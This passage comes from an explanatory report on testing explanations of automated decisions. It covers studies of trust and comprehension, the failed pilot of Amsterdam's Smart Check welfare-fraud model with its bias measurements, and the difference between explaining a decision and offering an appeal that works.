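The same interviews show why reported satisfaction is a poor substitute for a test. Before receiving any explanation, only four of the 24 participants said they did not understand the system well. One retired participant justified a high rating by mentioning television programmes about artificial intelligence.

After half an hour of questions and answers, four people rated their understanding higher than before and six, five affected people and one professional, rated it lower. A job-seeker explained, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." She may well have understood more than at the start. Schmude and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cheng and others in which people's measured understanding rose while their own estimate of it fell. A lender that kept only the notice with the best ratings could therefore discard one that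 had made applicants aware of what they didn't know.

Nine participants became more confident in their vote, and this did not depend on whether they felt they understood more. So people can come out of a good conversation more confident in a decision but no better able to explain the system.

Ratings have some value. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of people working with automated agents, developed a questionnaire about transparency, usability and how well users can predict an agent. Scores correlated with people's performance, but also with trust and with how socially competent the agent seemed, so a high score could partly reflect how much people liked the agent. A lender can use ratings to find a confusing paragraph, but it needs the four tasks to find out what readers can do.

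### Explanations that raise trust

Most experiments on explanation measure trust, sometimes because researchers assume that trust indicates understanding. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This correlation doesn't show whether the extra trust went to systems that deserved it.

*Social Explainability of AI*, a Coventry University study by Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues (2022), notes that passengers board aircraft without knowing how the planes work because they trust the authorities that supervise airlines. The study measured users' trust when AI systems came with "social" explanations (about outside certification, data security and privacy), technical explanations, or both.

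The effect depended on digital literacy. Among people with high digital literacy, more technical information went with more trust. Social explanations worked best for people with low digital literacy, who had the lowest trust of all when they received only technical information. Overall, combining technical and social explanations appeared to build more trust than social explanations alone.

This is useful evidence against sending everyone a technical account, but it doesn't show that anyone understood a system better or could have found an error in a decision. Telling people that a system is certified can also raise their trust in a bad system if the certifier missed the fault. Aircraft passengers are right to trust the supervision because inspectors can ground an aircraft. A deployer that mentions a certificate should therefore tell people what the certifier checked and what the certifier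 can prohibit.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022), lay people judged a symptom checker, an app that asks about symptoms and suggests a diagnosis. One type of explanation relied on social proof, or other people's cases. Participants seem to have trusted this method without understanding how it worked. Answers to the statement "It's easy to follow what the system does" were associated with answers about faith in the system when the explanation used social proof, but with answers about comprehension when it was of another type. The same survey question had measured two different things, which is a strong reason not to compare explanations by ratings alone.

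Schmude and colleagues summarise four further studies, and none gives a simple recipe:

- Szymanski and colleagues found that lay users preferred a chart to a text but had difficulty reading the chart correctly.
- Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations, and models whose workings were visible, improved lay people's comprehension.
- Bove and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of interactive explanations and found the opposite effect. They suggest that the subject may matter, since they had used car insurance and Cheng's team student admissions.
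- Bertrand and colleagues tested SHAP explanations of an automated financial adviser in a large survey. The explanations neither increased understanding nor helped people trust the adviser to a suitable degree.

These participants were lay people or users who could choose whether to follow a recommendation. An applicant has no such choice about a refusal, so their results do not transfer to her. Neither do results for professionals, such as the education and property workers in the experiment by Bell and colleagues.

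Explanations worded by a language model need separate tests. Atf and Lewis concentrate on AI that does not generate text, and a fluent letter can be convincing even when it misstates whether a feature counted for or against the applicant, as language models did with credit data in a 2026 comparison. A lender can test for this by giving half the participants an accurate letter and the other half an equally fluent one that wrongly says the short job history counted in the applicant's favour. Both groups also receive the table of figures. If they trust their letters equally, their trust is no evidence that the letters are right. A chatbot that answers questions should be tested the same way, especially since experiments on interactive explanations have had conflicting results.

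### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam removed most of the technical opacity from its welfare-fraud model before trying it on real applicants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. Caseworkers read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

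In 2019, the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

The developers chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that lets people read the curve for each feature separately. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these carried the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged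 about 7% of people in ordinary work. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

The developers also had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version show how much depended on this choice:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
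| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the third measure and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged across groups, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

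### The recipients' council objects

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented the people the model would screen. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, recalls wanting to know whether it would help or hurt her. The council's criticism led the developers to use fewer features and drop age. The project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, presents this as meaningful participation. But after six months the council stopped cooperating, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

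An example with invented error rates illustrates this argument. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 15% of the rest finds 24 cases of fraud and causes about 146 honest people to be investigated. The city could answer that Smart Check was meant to find any serious error, not only fraud, so it would have had more than 30 cases to find. That weakens the example but leaves open whether finding such errors justifies investigating so many people.

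### Bias tests and pilot

In May 2022, the city's analysts tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' errors, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

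The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse among the remaining cases. This nearly removed the difference between the two groups. In internal tests, the model also seemed better than caseworkers at picking out applications for investigation. However, Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened another gap, between full-time parents and everyone else.

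The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, did not. He warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, and that the city could keep finding such subgroups indefinitely.

The pilot with real applicants ran in 2023, between April and July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, or between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias by gender and nationality had also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

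Lighthouse Reports considers the excess of flags easy to explain and fix. Cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among new applications, so the threshold was too low. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as clearly, and some of it may have been chance. In an invented example, half the 1,600 applicants are women, and the model wrongly flags 120 of the 800 women and 98 of the 800 men. Women are then 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 6 percentage points, which includes zero. The example illustrates the position of the city, whose project manager, Paul de Koning, said it could not definitely say that the model was not discriminating.

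In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's end to autumn 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city's research platform gives a more favourable account, in which the pilot produced positive results on the chosen measures and ended because of political concerns. The critical account is better supported, because Lighthouse Reports analysed the city's own results for each group, and Groot Wassink later told the council that the pilot had shown enormous bias. But privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier figures.

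Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on their bias but has postponed it several times. The Participation Council no longer exists. The city council decided to repeal the ordinance it was based on (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), following a proposal dated 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the pilot ended. The timing does not prove a connection. The city has since set up an Advisory Council, but its rules bar former members of the Participation Council from joining (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

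### What better explanation could have prevented

Better explanations for applicants would not have prevented the two failures that ended the pilot. A flagged woman could have received a complete and accurate explanation of her score and still not have known that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, since gender was not among its features. Only counting errors by group could reveal this. The other failure, the low threshold, was a design fault that staff could have found by comparing the training data with ordinary applications.

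An explanation could have helped an applicant whose file contained a wrong address or an outdated figure for her assets, if the city had shown her this information before the investigation began. Neither the register nor Lighthouse Reports describes a test of whether flagged applicants could find such errors. According to the register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that a decision becomes harder to contest when a human has the final say, because the affected person must also understand how the decision-maker used the model's recommendation. An applicant in Amsterdam would have needed to know how the investigators interpreted her flag, which the model's curves could not show her.

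Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of development. Earlier disclosure would have let them debate, before the city spent the money, whether it should profile applicants at all.

The Participation Council differs because its members heard the plan explained in three meetings and rejected it. De Koning thought the group was too emotional ever to agree. But its members had identified features that could discriminate and raised a serious point about proportionality, which suggests they understood the project well enough. If a deployer counts an explanation as successful only when people accept the system, it will mistake an informed objection for a failure to understand.

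An accessible explanation can lead people to trust a model more than they should, as the public register's entry on Smart Check shows. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. It still lists as advantages that the model assesses applications better than a staff member and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Residents can learn from the entry which data the model used, but not that the pilot failed to confirm either claim. A test would probably find that people understood the entry but came away with a false belief about the model.

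### Explanation or appeal

Some people would rather have an appeal that works than any explanation. Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients in Amsterdam, feared that officials would use the model to "hide themselves behind digital walls". The Robodebt case supports this view, because the department kept raising debts after tribunals rejected its method. The Delft study of Rotterdam's model also found that explanation methods could reduce only some of the dangers.

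The usual argument for explaining a decision is that an appeal needs grounds. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under European data protection law, treats understanding how a model works and why it reached a particular decision as a precondition for contesting it. But not every explanation supplies grounds. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and tries to change her situation, from contestation, in which she argues that the decision was wrong. Advice to clear a debt, for example, helps her seek recourse but doesn't give her grounds to contest the decision.

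A decision can be wrong by the deployer's own standards in two ways. For example, a lender might refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 0.45. Of 100 applicants whose risk really is 0.80, about 20 would repay. Refusing those 20 misjudges them but follows the lender's policy. If an applicant's true details put her risk at 0.30 but the lender used 0.80, refusing her violates the policy itself.

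Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations do not reliably reveal either error. If a counterfactual shows that the applicant would have got the loan with ten euros more income, she may reasonably think that ten euros should not matter. But the lender can reply that it should have refused the slightly richer applicant as well. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, the model is probably wrong somewhere near her case, but correcting it might still leave her estimate above the limit.

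They name three kinds of evidence that do justify a reversal:

| Evidence | In the applicant's case | Who can find it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong value in the record | She repaid the debt in January | She can, if the notice lists the facts used |
| Overruling evidence that the model ignored | She has a contract that guarantees her income | She can, if she knows what the model left out |
| Equally well-supported models that disagree | Another model would approve her | The lender or an auditor |

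The third kind is the most debatable. If the lender approved everyone whom any good model would approve, it would take on more risk than it had chosen, and the more models it tried, the more people it would have to accept. When models disagree, it seems better to have a person examine the case than to approve it automatically. The other two kinds are strong grounds, and both depend on information that the applicant can get only from the lender.

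An appeal can also work without the applicant giving grounds. The deployer could re-examine any case on request and have to show that its decision was right, which would have helped Robodebt's recipients more than any letter. The reviewer would still need an explanation of the original decision, and couldn't consider a contract that nobody told the applicant to send.

How much each part matters depends on which one is weakest. Suppose 100 applicants receive a refusal because of a wrong debt figure. The number of refusals that the lender corrects is:

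100 × share who notice the error × share of those who object × share of objections that succeed

If a lender wrongly refuses 100 applicants, 60% of them see the error, half of those object, and reviewers accept 10% of the objections, the lender corrects 3 refusals. With a better notice that lets 90% see the error, it corrects between 4 and 5. With a fair review that accepts 80% of the objections, it corrects 24 under the old notice and 36 under the better one. But if the notice is so poor that only 5% of the applicants see the error, even the fair review corrects just 2.

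A deployer can measure these shares in use by randomly sending each applicant one of two versions of a notice and counting the objections and reversals that follow each version. It also has to re-examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody objected to. Otherwise, it might mistake silence for agreement when applicants had not noticed an error or had seen no point in objecting.
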